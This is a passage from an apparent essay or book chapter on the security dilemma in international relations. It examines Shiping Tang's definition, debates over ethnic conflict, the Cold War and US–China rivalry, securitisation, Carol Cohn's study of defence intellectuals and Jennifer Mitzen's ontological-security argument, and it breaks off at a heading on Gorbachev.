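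Tyler Jost, Kertzer and two colleagues studied records of 2,685 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more hawks dominated the discussion, the more likely presidents were to choose conflict, even when the researchers accounted for the president's own views. A leader's choice of advisers, made long before a crisis begins, may therefore affect how the government resolves its dilemmas.

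In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that quick, intuitive judgement favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought leans towards diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment under time pressure and an analysis of Cold War texts by American foreign policy elites. A leader with months to consider a rival's new weapons might therefore do better than a respondent with a few minutes, but may lose that advantage in a crisis.

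Public opinion can also limit leaders' choices. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston used a 2015 survey experiment in China to test how people would judge a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose above the baseline if the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, pointed to the harm that conflict would do to development, or accepted mediation by the United Nations. It fell below the baseline if he backed down after American military threats, most clearly among nationalists and hawks. An American government that chose deterrence over reassurance, hoping to make China give way, could therefore make it harder for a Chinese leader to do so.

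## Which conflicts are security dilemmas at all?

Recognizing a rival's fear helps only when the rival is acting out of fear. Shiping Tang, a political scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks scholars have stretched the term "security dilemma" over many conflicts that fail this condition. In *The Security Dilemma: A Conceptual Analysis* (2009), he listed what Butterfield, Herz and Jervis had said about the dilemma and asked which of those features a conflict must have to count as one. His criteria exclude Britain's rivalry with Nazi Germany and the first years of the Cold War.

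### Tang's three conditions

Tang found eight features in the three founders' accounts, though not every founder stressed all of them.

| Feature | Its place in Tang's analysis |
|---|---|
| Anarchy is the ultimate source | **Essential** |
| States cannot be sure of each other's intentions, so they fear each other | Follows from anarchy |
| Neither side means to threaten the other | **Essential** |
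| States build up power, which always includes some ability to attack | **Essential** |
| Measures and countermeasures feed on each other, often in a spiral | Consequence |
| Some of these measures leave a state less safe | Consequence |
| The result can be tragic, such as an avoidable war | Consequence |
| Material and psychological factors make the dilemma milder or worse | Regulates severity |

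Tang does not call a conflict a security dilemma if any of the three essential conditions is missing, however much fear the conflict contains. In *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, Tang (2010) describes anarchy as a necessary condition that permits the dilemma but does not directly cause it. According to Bilgic (2012), in *Towards a new societal security dilemma*, Tang's theory holds that anarchy makes states uncertain, uncertainty makes them afraid, and fear leads them to compete for power. This competition activates the dormant dilemma, which can then lead to war through a spiral.

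Tang does not identify a security dilemma by its consequences, because other conflicts have them too. Hitler's policy defeated itself when he lost the Second World War, but nobody would infer that he wanted only safety. Deterrence can also backfire. And in a genuine dilemma, some of the steps that states take do make them safer.

The same reasoning distinguishes a security dilemma from a spiral. An active dilemma tends to produce a spiral, but a spiral does not prove that there is a dilemma, because any two hostile states can respond to each other's arms with more arms, even if both plan to attack.

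Regulators such as geography, hatred and resentment affect only how severe a dilemma becomes. Tang rejects Jervis's balance between offence and defence as "a theoretical hoax that holds little value". They disagree less than this suggests, because Jervis based much of the balance on geography, which Tang accepts as a regulator.

### Expanding in order to feel safe

Which conflicts count as security dilemmas depends on what Tang means by malign. He separates motives, which are a state's preferences among goals, from intentions, which are its preferences among ways of reaching them. All states want some power, but malign states, unlike benign ones, seek it by deliberately threatening others. A government that seizes a neighbour's territory out of fear therefore counts as malign, even though its goal is safety.

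Many realists would object. Taliaferro argues in *Security Seeking under Anarchy* that states often expand because their leaders mistakenly believe that aggression is the only way to be secure. Tang refuses to call such expansion defensive. He argues that if fear is enough to make a conquest benign, there is no difference between benign and malign states.

In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) quotes Nikita Khrushchev telling Soviet leaders in 1957 that Soviet pressure on Turkey and Iran after 1945 had been "a stupidity", because it drove both countries towards the United States and Britain. Khrushchev did not say whether the Soviet Union had needed influence on its southern border to be safe, or had merely sought it too roughly. Under Tang's definition, the conflict was not a security dilemma in either case, because the Soviet government threatened its neighbours on purpose.

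Jervis agrees that for some purposes a state's motive makes no difference. If no reasonable offer can make an insecure state feel safe, conciliating it is as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor. He cites Henry Kissinger's view that revolutionary governments disrupt the international order less because they are inherently aggressive than because nobody can reassure them.

But Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, which Tang's scheme handles less well. In this kind, both sides would give up expansion if they could be safe, but changes in relative power, new technology or their own ideas of what safety requires make safety unattainable. Suppose two peaceful states each feel safe only with the larger army. Tang's conditions can all hold, since neither state has to intend any threat to the other, but no agreement can satisfy both. Benign intentions on both sides make reassurance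 possible, but it may still fail.

### Ethnic wars and the harm in a loose label

In the 1990s scholars began to apply the security dilemma to wars inside collapsing states, especially Yugoslavia. Posen (1993), in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, argued that when central authority breaks down, ethnic groups face something like anarchy. Each has to protect itself, attack becomes easier than defence, and a group may see a brief chance to strike. Stuart Kaufman added that leaders can start the process. He argued that the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic's deliberate policies led to a security dilemma, which anarchy then sustained and nobody could stop once it had taken hold.

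Tang accepts that a collapsing state can create the kind of anarchy the theory requires, but his objection is about intentions. Kaufman also wrote that people engage in ethnic violence only if they actively want to harm each other, and people who already want that have malign intentions. Leaders who stir up hatred can aggravate an existing dilemma, but in Tang's view they cannot create one by making people want to hurt their neighbours.

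Paul Roe began closer to Tang's position. Roe (1999), in *The Intra-State Security Dilemma*, asked when ethnic conflict is a tragedy in Butterfield's sense, in which nobody set out to do harm. By 2001 he had widened the concept into three kinds:

- In a **tight** dilemma, both sides want only security and could both have it, but they wrongly believe that their needs conflict.
- In a **regular** dilemma, both sides still want only security, but what one needs in order to feel safe really does conflict with what the other needs.
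- In a **loose** dilemma, at least one side wants more than security.

Roe's regular dilemma is useful because it captures something that Jervis's deep dilemma also does. Tang finds Roe's loose dilemma the most damaging because it drops the requirement that neither side be malign. Without that requirement, the term "security dilemma" covers almost any conflict in which somebody feels unsafe.

Roe's case of Croatia illustrates the difference. Tang regards the Croatian leader Franjo Tudjman as an aggressor, which rules out a security dilemma between Croats and Serbs. He allows that Milosevic's words and conduct may have made Tudjman one, and that Milosevic may have been one too.

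Calling a conflict a security dilemma matters because the label suggests a remedy. If two groups merely fear each other, outside governments can send monitors, guarantee borders and help each side see what the other is doing. If one leader wants territory, the same measures may treat his victims as equally responsible and give him time to prepare. But punishing a frightened group as an aggressor confirms its fears. Jervis points out that governments that want to be reconciled are drawn to the security dilemma because it is a "no fault" explanation, whether or not it is true.

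Mitchell (2019) takes the opposite view in *The cycle of insecurity*, arguing that disputes over definitions have obscured the theory's main insight. He treats the security dilemma as a model of a cycle present in all conflict. He has a point, because fear and counter-fear also grow in wars that an aggressor began. But Tang already calls that process a "spiral". Using separate terms keeps Mitchell's insight while preserving the question a mediator most needs to answer, which is whether fear caused the conflict or resulted from it.

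### Do most conflicts involve an aggressor?

Randall Schweller thinks the security dilemma explains much less than his fellow realists suppose. In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), he argued that if every state wanted only security, and all of them knew it, they would have nothing to fear. States arm because some states want more. When a state is arming to expand, its neighbours are right to fear it, and "dilemma" is the wrong word for a contest between an aggressor and its targets. He returned to the subject in *The logic and illogic of the security dilemma and contemporary realism* (2010), a response to the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner.

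Schweller's argument is right about what starts the fear, but it doesn't show that every conflict must involve an aggressor. As Copeland pointed out, two harmless states can frighten each other when neither knows the other is harmless. Schweller's claim is therefore partly about how many conflicts involve an aggressor.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on whether one counts states or conflicts. Suppose that four-fifths of states are benign, the rest are malign, and states pair off at random. Of 100 pairs, 64 would contain two benign states, 32 one of each kind, and 4 two malign states. If one in eight of the all-benign pairs and half of the other pairs fall into serious conflict, there are 8 conflicts between benign states, 16 between a benign and a malign state, and 2 between malign states. Malign states are then involved in 18 of the 26 conflicts, or 69 per cent, although they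 make up only a fifth of all states.

Schweller could thus be right about most conflicts even if most states were harmless. Half of the benign governments in serious conflict, however, face another benign state. The 8 conflicts between benign states contain 16 such governments, and the 16 mixed conflicts contain another 16. A benign government that studied the causes of wars and applied the 69 per cent to its own rival would therefore be too suspicious.

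Russia's invasion of Ukraine has strengthened the case for Schweller's kind of realism. In *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, Rendall (2022) argues that neither offensive nor defensive realists can fully explain such reckless aggression, because both assume that states pursue security. He contends that states can survive with many different policies, so the international system does not eliminate every state that pursues something other than security.

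### Germany, the Cold War and the rivalry with China

Under Tang's conditions, whether a great-power rivalry is a security dilemma depends mostly on the states' intentions, because all great powers exist under anarchy and have weapons that can be used for attack.

| Rivalry | Anarchy | Build-up of power | No malign intentions on either side | Result on Tang's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain and Germany, 1935–39** | Yes | Yes | No | No dilemma |
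| **United States and Soviet Union, 1944–48** | Yes | Yes | No, according to Tang; historians disagree | A spiral without a dilemma |
| **United States and China today** | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Undecided |

Germany in the 1930s is the easiest case to rule out as a security dilemma. Jervis notes that most states treat survival as a precondition for their other goals, whereas Nazi Germany was willing to risk its survival for a chance to remake the world. A. J. P. Taylor's *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), the best-known dissent, presented Hitler as an opportunist whose foreign policy resembled that of earlier German statesmen. Most historians think Taylor gave too little weight to Hitler's long-standing plans for conquest in the east. Even Taylor's version hardly makes the case a security dilemma, since a leader who threatens his neighbours whenever he sees an opening is malign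 in Tang's sense.

Historians are much more divided over the Cold War. The orthodox school blames an expansionist Soviet Union driven by ideology, and the revisionists blame American ideology and the needs of American capitalism. In both accounts, one side is the aggressor, so neither describes a security dilemma as Tang defines it. Melvyn Leffler, by contrast, attributed the start of the Cold War partly to the security dilemma, but Marc Trachtenberg argued that Leffler had understated the Soviet threat.

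Tang classifies the years from about 1944 to 1948 as a spiral but not a dilemma, because he considers the Soviet Union under Stalin a malign state. Some evidence supports him. In 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov privately told an American correspondent that the Soviet government would meet Western concessions with further demands.

Jervis suggests using archives to test whether a conflict was a security dilemma. In a true dilemma, each side would have regretted the conflict, seen its own conduct as defending the status quo, and welcomed steps to make relations more stable. Fear of being exploited, more than the disputes themselves, would have been the main obstacle to a settlement. If the two governments could have read each other's archives at the time, they would have avoided much of the conflict.

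Archival evidence has been surprising in both directions. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Western leaders concluded that Stalin would run high risks to expand communism. Documents released later suggest that he approved the attack only because he was convinced the United States would not resist. Tang's verdict stands, since Stalin was still willing to support an invasion, but he was less reckless than Western leaders believed, and deterrence might have been easier than they feared.

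Whether the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 counts as a security dilemma depends on how far one traces Soviet motives. Soviet worries about American missiles and Cuba's safety suggest that it was one. More recent scholarship suggests that Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to press the United States over West Berlin, which would make the move offensive. But he seems to have cared about Berlin because he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, and those aims were largely defensive. Tang focuses on intentions, so he asks only whether Khrushchev deliberately threatened others. This makes the crisis easier to classify but ignores the fears that a settlement would have had to address.

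Jervis concluded that the Cold War contained elements of a deep security dilemma but was rooted in a clash between social systems with rival plans for the world. Under those conditions, mutual security was largely unattainable, and the conflict could not truly end until Soviet foreign policy changed fundamentally. He reached much the same conclusion as Tang without having to decide that one side was simply malign.

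The military rivalry between the United States and China easily passes the first two tests. The Pentagon's estimate of China's nuclear warheads rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. A larger arsenal could ensure that some Chinese missiles survive an American first strike. It could also discourage the United States from intervening in a war that China started.

The test of intentions depends heavily on Taiwan, which China claims and has never ruled out taking by force, and which the United States supplies with arms. If Chinese leaders want only to prevent formal independence, and American leaders want only to prevent conquest, both are defending the status quo and the rivalry comes close to a genuine security dilemma. If China intends to take the island once it is strong enough, or the United States intends to use it to hold China down, Tang's condition is not met. Thomas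 Christensen pointed out in 1999 that Taiwan also undermines the usual remedy of buying only defensive weapons. Taiwan could not conquer anything with a missile shield, but Chinese leaders may fear that the shield would make it safer for the island to declare independence.

Tang's framework covers pairs of states, and he acknowledges that a third party complicates the problem. China could intend to attack Taiwan but not the United States. Tang has also argued that China followed an offensive strategy under Mao Zedong and a defensive one under Deng Xiaoping, so in his view a classification holds only for a particular period. Because of the debate over whether China's aims have changed since then, nobody can yet fill in the third cell of the table with confidence.

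### Fewer dilemmas, with a deeper source

Tang's definition supports both sides of the debate over inevitability. It counts few conflicts as security dilemmas, so more conflicts are explained by governments' choices to threaten others. Hitler, for example, chose a war that anarchy only permitted. But the conflicts that do qualify have no aggressor whose removal would end them. New leaders might ease such a dilemma, but anarchy, its source, would remain.

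Tang believes that a genuine dilemma generally does not lead to war, which would make this structural remainder fairly mild. His definition of the dilemma helps to produce that result. Suppose a frightened but peaceful state decides to attack before its rival grows stronger. Its intentions then become malign, so the conflict stops counting as a security dilemma shortly before the war begins. Tang recognises that a state can move from defensive to offensive strategies while still wanting only security. Anyone who classifies wars by the intentions present at their outbreak will therefore attribute some of them to aggressors, even though those states became aggressive partly out of fear.

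His earlier article *Fear in International Politics* (2008) deals more directly with whether states are forced into rivalry. It argues that theorists can take only two basic positions on fear. Offensive realists always assume the worst about other states, and all other schools do not. Neither position follows from anarchy, the wish to survive or any other shared premise, so both sides have to add a premise of their own. Tang also disputes Mearsheimer's claim that the security dilemma expresses the logic of offensive realism, because if all states deliberately threaten others whenever they can gain by it, none of them is in a security dilemma.

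Tang and Wendt both call anarchy permissive, but they disagree about whether a security dilemma remains when states become friends. Tang holds that it lies dormant and that a new competition for power could activate it. Wendt holds that a security dilemma consists of distrust that states have learned, so states that count each other's safety as their own do not have one. The practical difference is modest in calm periods but would matter more after a sudden shift of power, when Tang would expect the dilemma to return and Wendt would expect the friendship to shape how each side interpreted the shift.

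Bilgic, who builds on Wendt, thinks sorting states into benign and malign is "inconsequential". He would ask instead how leaders understand security and which tools they choose to achieve it. He also argues that theories which start from anarchy cannot establish who was responsible for Yugoslavia's wars, because if the collapse of authority forced every group to look after itself, no leader could have done otherwise. In his account, politicians built the divided identities and the anarchy that these theories take for granted. This is a fair criticism of the more deterministic writers, but "inconsequential" goes too far, because whether reassurance succeeds depends on how the other side intends to use it. Tang's definition of intentions, as preferences among means, also already covers something close to Bilgic's question about tools.

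### Classifying a conflict without knowing intentions

Applying Tang's third condition requires knowledge that governments usually lack. Booth and Wheeler avoid this problem by defining the dilemma from the viewpoint of a leader who must decide without certainty. Tang thinks they seriously misunderstand the concept. When a leader is unsure about the intentions of a state that is in fact aggressive, Booth and Wheeler's definition counts the conflict as a security dilemma and Tang's does not.

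| Situation between two armed states | Booth and Wheeler | Tang |
|---|---|---|
| Both benign, each unsure of the other | Dilemma | Dilemma |
| Both benign, each convinced that the other is an aggressor | No dilemma: each sees a strategic challenge | Dilemma |
| One aggressor, and a benign state that is unsure of it | Dilemma for the benign state | No dilemma |
| One aggressor, and a benign state that has recognised it | No dilemma: a strategic challenge | No dilemma |

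Tang concedes that it is hard to know what a leader really thinks at the time, but calls this "a totally different issue". He is right logically, since two states can be harmless whether or not anybody knows it. His reply is less satisfactory for policy, which was his reason for objecting to loose usage. A minister who must choose between deterrence and reassurance cannot use the category when only historians can tell which conflicts belong in it.

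Even historians may be unable to tell whether a conflict was a security dilemma. Jervis warns that scholars still cannot agree whether the First World War came from one, so they should expect no clear answer about the Cold War. New documents help, and Radchenko (2017), in *Bullies*, describes dozens of historians using declassified files to explain the Cold War and assign responsibility for it. But he says that in this newer work, historians take the leaders at their word. Leaders who threatened others often said, and perhaps believed, that they were defending themselves.

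Tang suggests that governments, which must judge a state's present intentions without archival evidence, can watch how it treats other states or signal their own benign intentions and see how it responds. Both methods would have helped Britain identify Hitler's aims, though the clearest evidence came only after he had taken Austria and much of Czechoslovakia. With either method, the observing government may itself affect a rival's intentions, because a state that is still undecided may respond to how others treat it, as Tudjman may have responded to Milosevic.

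## Do states and experts help to produce the threats they fear?

When Tang classifies a conflict, he takes the two states as given and asks what each intends. Critical theorists ask how governments and their advisers come to see a rival as a threat, and who benefits when they do. Different authors trace this perception to academic theory, national identity, political speech, professional jargon or the habits of a long rivalry, so an objection that refutes one argument may not apply to the others.

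### Theories that take the world as given

In *Social Forces, States and World Orders* (1981), the Canadian scholar Robert Cox distinguished problem-solving theory from critical theory. Problem-solving theorists accept the existing order and try to make it work better, while critical theorists ask how that order came about and what might change it. For example, a problem-solving theorist might calculate how many missiles two superpowers can keep without tempting either to strike first. A critical theorist would ask how the two blocs formed and who gains from their confrontation.

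Cox wrote that "theory is always for someone and for some purpose". He thought Waltz's approach, which he called neorealism, suited great powers that wanted to manage a system they already dominated.

Cox himself explained rivalry partly by changes inside societies. In the mid-nineteenth century Britain led a fairly open world economy. Industrial workers then gained a political voice, and governments took on more responsibility for their welfare. In Cox's account this produced a more nationalist kind of state, which protected its home industries, and the open economy gave way to rival empires. There was no world government before or after the change, so anarchy alone cannot explain it. A realist could point instead to the rise of a united Germany after 1871. Both developments took place over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. Cox limited critical theory to alternative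 orders that could feasibly develop out of the present one.

Richard Ashley's *The Poverty of Neorealism* (1984) was a much angrier attack. Ashley argued that neorealists take states and their interests as given, and then explain world politics by how states clash. In his view, they therefore cannot ask how people made states or keep remaking them, a complaint close to Wendt's later charge of reification. For example, neorealists in 1984 treated the Soviet Union as one of the two fixed poles of the system, but in 1991 it broke up into fifteen states, largely because of its internal politics.

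Robert Gilpin, one of the realists Ashley had criticised, replied that realists know states are historical creations. He argued that people have always formed groups, and that these groups have always come into conflict, whatever form they took. The Soviet example also supports Gilpin, since two of the fifteen new states, Russia and Ukraine, later went to war. Waltz accepted the problem-solving label and answered that people have to live in the present world even if critics hope to transcend it. His answer is a fair defence of studying how to manage a rivalry, but it does not show that the rivalry is permanent.

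### Danger and national identity

In *Writing Security* (1992), David Campbell argued that governments need foreign dangers to define their own nation. Because a nation has no fixed essence, its leaders have to keep telling citizens who they are, and they do this partly by naming what is foreign and threatening. Campbell accepts that many things in the world can kill people, but he argues that there are far too many for any government to treat them all as threats, and that the ones it chooses partly reflect how it defines the nation.

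Campbell's main case is the United States in the early Cold War. In 1950 American officials wrote NSC-68, a secret planning paper that called for a large military build-up. They wrote in it that the country would probably pursue part of its policy even without a Soviet threat. Campbell takes this as evidence that the policy concerned American identity as well as Soviet power. The government had also been investigating the loyalty of its employees since 1947, which made opposition to communism part of being a good American.

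NSC-68 is weaker evidence than it looks. It described building a healthy international community as the policy the United States would pursue even without a Soviet threat, and it listed containment of the Soviet Union separately. A threat that helps to unite a nation can also be real, and US officials had good reasons for alarm. Soviet forces controlled much of Eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

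Campbell's claim is also hard to test. If a government loses one enemy and soon names another, he can say that it needed a replacement, but it might also have named the new enemy because it faced a new danger. A better test is whether a political community can do without foreign enemies. Jennifer Mitzen (2006), in *Ontological Security in World Politics*, suggests that Europe has developed an identity that does not depend on them, partly through its governments' habit of consulting one another. If she is right, naming foreign dangers is a common way to maintain an identity but not the only one.

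### Securitisation

Campbell studied what talk of danger does for a nation over decades. The Copenhagen School studies a shorter process, in which someone persuades others to treat a particular issue as a matter of survival. Buzan helped to found the school, and Lene Hansen was one of its critics. In *The Evolution of International Security Studies* (2009), they trace their connection with it to the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, where Ole Wæver also worked.

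Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their terms, an issue becomes a security issue when a speaker presents it as an existential threat and an audience accepts that the threat justifies measures outside normal politics. Until the audience accepts this, the speaker has only attempted to make the issue one of security. The American case for invading Iraq in 2003 has all of these elements.

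| Part of the theory | Iraq, 2002–03 |
|---|---|
| **Speaker** | President George W. Bush and his officials |
| **What needs protection** | The American people and international peace |
| **Existential threat** | Iraq's supposed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes |
| **Audience** | Congress, the American public and the United Nations Security Council |
| **Exceptional measure** | A preventive invasion |

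Congress authorised force against Iraq in October 2002, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. The United States then invaded without the Security Council's approval. Inspectors later found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. They also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe he might still have some. His bluff, aimed partly at a neighbour he feared, had made the American claim that he had such weapons easier to believe.

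Securitisation worsens a security dilemma by narrowing leaders' options in the dilemma of response. A leader who has convinced the public that a rival threatens the nation's survival will find it hard to offer that rival reassurance later.

Securitisation theory describes accurate warnings as well as it describes false alarms like the one over Iraq. Winston Churchill spent much of the 1930s warning that German rearmament was a mortal danger, and for years most of his audience was unconvinced. The Copenhagen School would call this a failed attempt at securitisation, even though Churchill was right about Germany. The School deliberately leaves aside whether a threat is real, although it accepts that a claim is easier to make when there are tanks on the border. Its theory can therefore explain how a threat came to dominate politics, but it does not help a government decide whether to believe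 a warning.

It is also unclear which audience has to accept the claim. In the Iraqi case, Congress accepted it but the Security Council did not, and the invasion happened anyway. A researcher who chooses the audience after the event can always find one that agreed. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to say beforehand whose consent the speaker needed.

### What defence intellectuals can say

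Politicians usually rely on specialists to understand military threats. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Carol Cohn (1987) studied these specialists at first hand. In the summer of 1984 she and 47 other college teachers attended a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy. She then spent a year at a university centre on defence technology and arms control, where she went to lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students.

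Cohn liked many of the analysts and wanted to know how such decent people could discuss nuclear war so calmly. Part of her answer was their vocabulary, such as "collateral damage" for dead civilians and "clean" for bombs with less radioactive fallout. But she came to think that blunter words would make little difference, because the whole system of ideas was built around weapons and left people out.

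She quotes a published argument about a world in which every missile carries a single warhead. Because destroying one missile in its silo takes about two warheads, the writer concluded that an aggressor would end up worse off than its victim. If each side had 1,000 such missiles and one side fired them all, the attacker would have none left and the victim would have 500. But the attacker would be worse off only if missiles were all that counted, since a thousand nuclear explosions would have devastated the victim's country.

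The arithmetic is still more useful than Cohn allows. If two rivals each had 1,000 missiles with ten warheads apiece, either could use 200 missiles to destroy all of the other's and have 800 left. Each side would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, which is the danger Jervis warned about, and a treaty limiting such missiles could save many lives. But nobody can learn from these figures why either government would want a war in the first place.

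As an experiment, Cohn also asked the analysts well-informed questions in plain English, and they treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she used their jargon, they answered at length, but she could no longer express her own concerns. For example, anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist, and the nearest professional term, "strategic stability", refers to the balance of weapons.

One habit Cohn describes contributes directly to the security dilemma. Analysts told her that since they could not know Soviet intentions, they had to plan as if the Soviet Union meant to use every weapon it had. She noticed that people who ask only what a rival can do soon assume that the rival intends to do it, so ordinary professional caution leads to misplaced certainty. Cohn also mentions interviews by Steven Kull in which some strategists seemed aware that their models did not match reality,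 but said they kept using them because other people believed in them.

Cohn herself acknowledges that it is unclear how much this affects policy. She suspected that the language was mostly a "gloss" over decisions officials had made for other reasons. If so, reforming it would not remove the weapons. Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, still lists as an open question whether sanitised language distorts decisions or makes leaders readier to use nuclear weapons. Larkin, who read Cohn as a student and later became a nuclear scholar, admits she felt frustrated with outsiders who recoiled from the jargon. Her experience supports Cohn's narrower claim that learning the language changes the learner.

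Ken Booth had a similar education in Britain. In *Security and Self*, subtitled "Reflections of a Fallen Realist", Booth (1994) recalls that students of the 1960s had grown up with war films, air-raid shelters and news of crises over Berlin, so realism matched the picture of the world they already had. He compares them to children who find crumbs by the chimney on Christmas morning and take them as proof of Father Christmas. Booth thought that Cold War intellectuals had kept Cold War strategic studies going, but he wrote that the Cold War itself had kept the Cold War going.

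### Attachment to a rivalry

Mitzen's 2006 article explains how a rivalry could sustain itself in this way. She begins with a need for **ontological security**, a stable sense of who one is, as distinct from physical safety. People cannot plan if they don't know what to expect, and nobody can guard against every danger at once. They cope by relying on routines, so that they don't have to think about most questions. Because many of these routines involve others, people become attached to those relationships, including some that harm them.

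Routines can also change how people see themselves. Mitzen gives the example of a waiter who hopes to become an actor. He takes classes and goes to auditions, but everyone he meets treats him as a waiter. After ten years the auditions hardly seem worth the trouble, and he has come to think of himself as a waiter too.

She argues that something similar can happen to two states that each want only safety:

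1. Each is unsure of the other's motives, so it arms as a precaution.
2. After many rounds neither has learned what the other wants, but each can predict what the other will do.
3. Both governments come to depend on this predictability, because it lets them plan and tells them which dangers to take seriously.
4. Each begins to see itself as the competitor that its rival takes it for. Its older idea of itself as a peaceful state survives only as a private hope.

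A competitor in this sense is always ready to fight, but it is not greedy and wants no particular piece of territory. Mitzen thinks the certainty that a rivalry provides can sustain conflict between peaceful states, which most realists blame on uncertainty. She concludes that such states are no longer in a security dilemma, because they have come to prefer conflict: "only through conflict do they know who they are".

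One of Mitzen's two main illustrations is the later Cold War. John Foster Dulles, Kennedy, Nixon and Reagan had very different personalities, yet all reacted to Soviet moves with much the same distrust. When the Soviet Union began to make conciliatory gestures in the mid-1980s, American officials at first took them for tricks. Her other illustration is the Israeli-Palestinian peace process that followed the 1993 Oslo agreement. The process relied on small steps that would let each side learn to trust the other. In her account, Israel used loopholes to build settlements, the Palestinians did too little to curb terrorism, and neither side was as able to learn as the process assumed.

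That capacity depends on how a state holds to its routines. A state that holds to them reflexively can step back from them, notice that a rival has behaved generously and adjust, but one that holds to them rigidly treats them as ends in themselves, and even a peace offer feels like a threat.

The original stag hunt can show how attachment to a routine affects a state's choices, though the calculation is not Mitzen's. In that game, restraint was worth 4*p* and arming was worth 2 + *p*, where *p* is the estimated chance that the rival will show restraint. Suppose a state also loses *c* whenever it shows restraint, because it has given up a routine it relied on. Restraint is then worth 4*p* − *c*, which is at least as much as arming when *p* ≥ (2 + *c*)/3.

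| Loss from giving up the routine (*c*) | Confidence needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 1 | Certainty |
| More than 1 | No confidence is enough |

In the last row, the state arms even if it is sure its rival will hold back. Kydd's costly signals cannot help, because they work by raising *p*. Mitzen adds that rigid rivals do not properly take in good news about each other, so the signals may not even raise *p*.

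This gives some support to both sides of the argument about inevitability. Anarchy is the same in every row, so it does not force the state in the last row to arm. But that state is worse off than one that is merely uncertain, because better information would not release it. Wendt had already warned that a socially constructed rivalry can be hard to undo. On Mitzen's account, states may not be aware of their attachment, and a government that wants peace may no longer know how to act like a peaceful state.

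Her remedy is to give the rivals new routines before asking them to abandon the old ones. She suggests regular public meetings at which each government has to justify its conduct by commitments both have made, and thinks the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe may have worked this way. The aim is to reduce *c* in the calculation.

One objection is that states are not people and have no selves to protect. Mitzen replies that realists already assume states want to survive, although it is unclear what a state's body would be. East Germany, for example, ceased to exist in 1990 without a single citizen dying. She also argues that citizens depend on a stable national identity, which gives their state a reason to preserve it. *States and ontological security* uses historical examples to argue that the need for ontological security applies only to polities that claim to be its main source for their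 people.

Testing the theory is harder than defending its assumptions, because a frightened state and one attached to the conflict both keep arming, and observers cannot tell them apart by their weapons. Mitzen offers her cases as illustrations, not tests, but she expects that states with rigid routines will not look for a way out or debate what the other side wants. The Cold War fits this poorly, since Americans argued about Soviet aims throughout it and the two governments signed major arms control agreements in 1972. Mitzen also accepts that leaders may prolong a conflict for political advantage, which would look much the same from outside. In *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics*, Kinnvall and Mitzen (2020) judged that research on the subject had grown quickly but seemed to have reached an impasse.

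Conflicts inside states, where the two sides live close together, may be some of the best places to look for attachment. Mitchell describes Northern Ireland as a self-perpetuating cycle of insecurity in which each community's identity depended on the other's. That fits Mitzen's argument, although people there also had good reason to fear for their physical safety.

### Whose security?

Most writers on the security dilemma ask how states can be safe, and assume that the people inside them will then be safe too. Booth wanted security specialists to ask whom they represent. He had already given his own answer in *Security and Emancipation* (1991), arguing that states are a means to people's security and should not be treated as ends in themselves. A state defeats this purpose if it spends so much on protecting itself that its people suffer, like a householder who protects the house at the family's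 expense.

Booth defined emancipation as freeing people from whatever stops them from doing what they would freely choose to do. His examples include war, poverty, poor education and political oppression. He held that emancipation, rather than power or order, produces true security.

Most South Africans under apartheid had no vote and had more reason to fear their own police than any foreign army. The white government feared majority rule, and no promise from a neighbouring state could have removed that fear. Someone looking for a security dilemma would compare South Africa's fears with those of its neighbours, and could overlook these fears within the country. The government had the strongest armed forces in the region, secretly built six nuclear weapons and raided neighbouring countries that sheltered its opponents. Relations in the region improved greatly as apartheid ended, although the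 end of the Cold War and the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola also helped.

Lene Hansen made a related criticism of the Copenhagen School in *The Little Mermaid's Silent Security Dilemma* (2000). She argued that a theory that begins with somebody speaking about a threat will miss people who cannot safely speak. Her example was women in Pakistan at risk of so-called honour killings, who could put themselves in greater danger by asking for protection. Hansen uses "security dilemma" in an unusual sense, to mean a situation in which speaking and staying silent are both dangerous.

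One group's emancipation may frighten another. Croatian independence freed Croats from rule by Belgrade but left many Serbs in Croatia afraid of rule by Croats. Booth answers that nobody is truly free if their freedom harms someone else. This principle may be right, but it does little to help two frightened communities decide who should hold the weapons. Mohammed Ayoob, who wrote about security in poorer countries, objected that many people there suffer because the state is too weak, and that breaking it up in the name of emancipation could bring worse disorder.

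People also need protection from other states. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainians have depended on their own state and its army for most of the freedoms Booth lists. His argument gives a government good reason to ask whether its defence policy makes its own people safer, but the government still has to judge what its neighbour intends.

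## Have rivals ever got out of a security dilemma?

Wendt, Kydd, and Booth and Wheeler all believe that two armed states can stop fearing each other while anarchy lasts. If so, history ought to contain examples. In a good example, the two states still have no government above them, and a change between them makes each feel safer. The end of a rivalry is not enough, because rivalries also end when one side loses a war or falls apart.

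The end of the Cold War is the case these writers use most, and the one their critics have attacked hardest.

### What Gorbachev gave up

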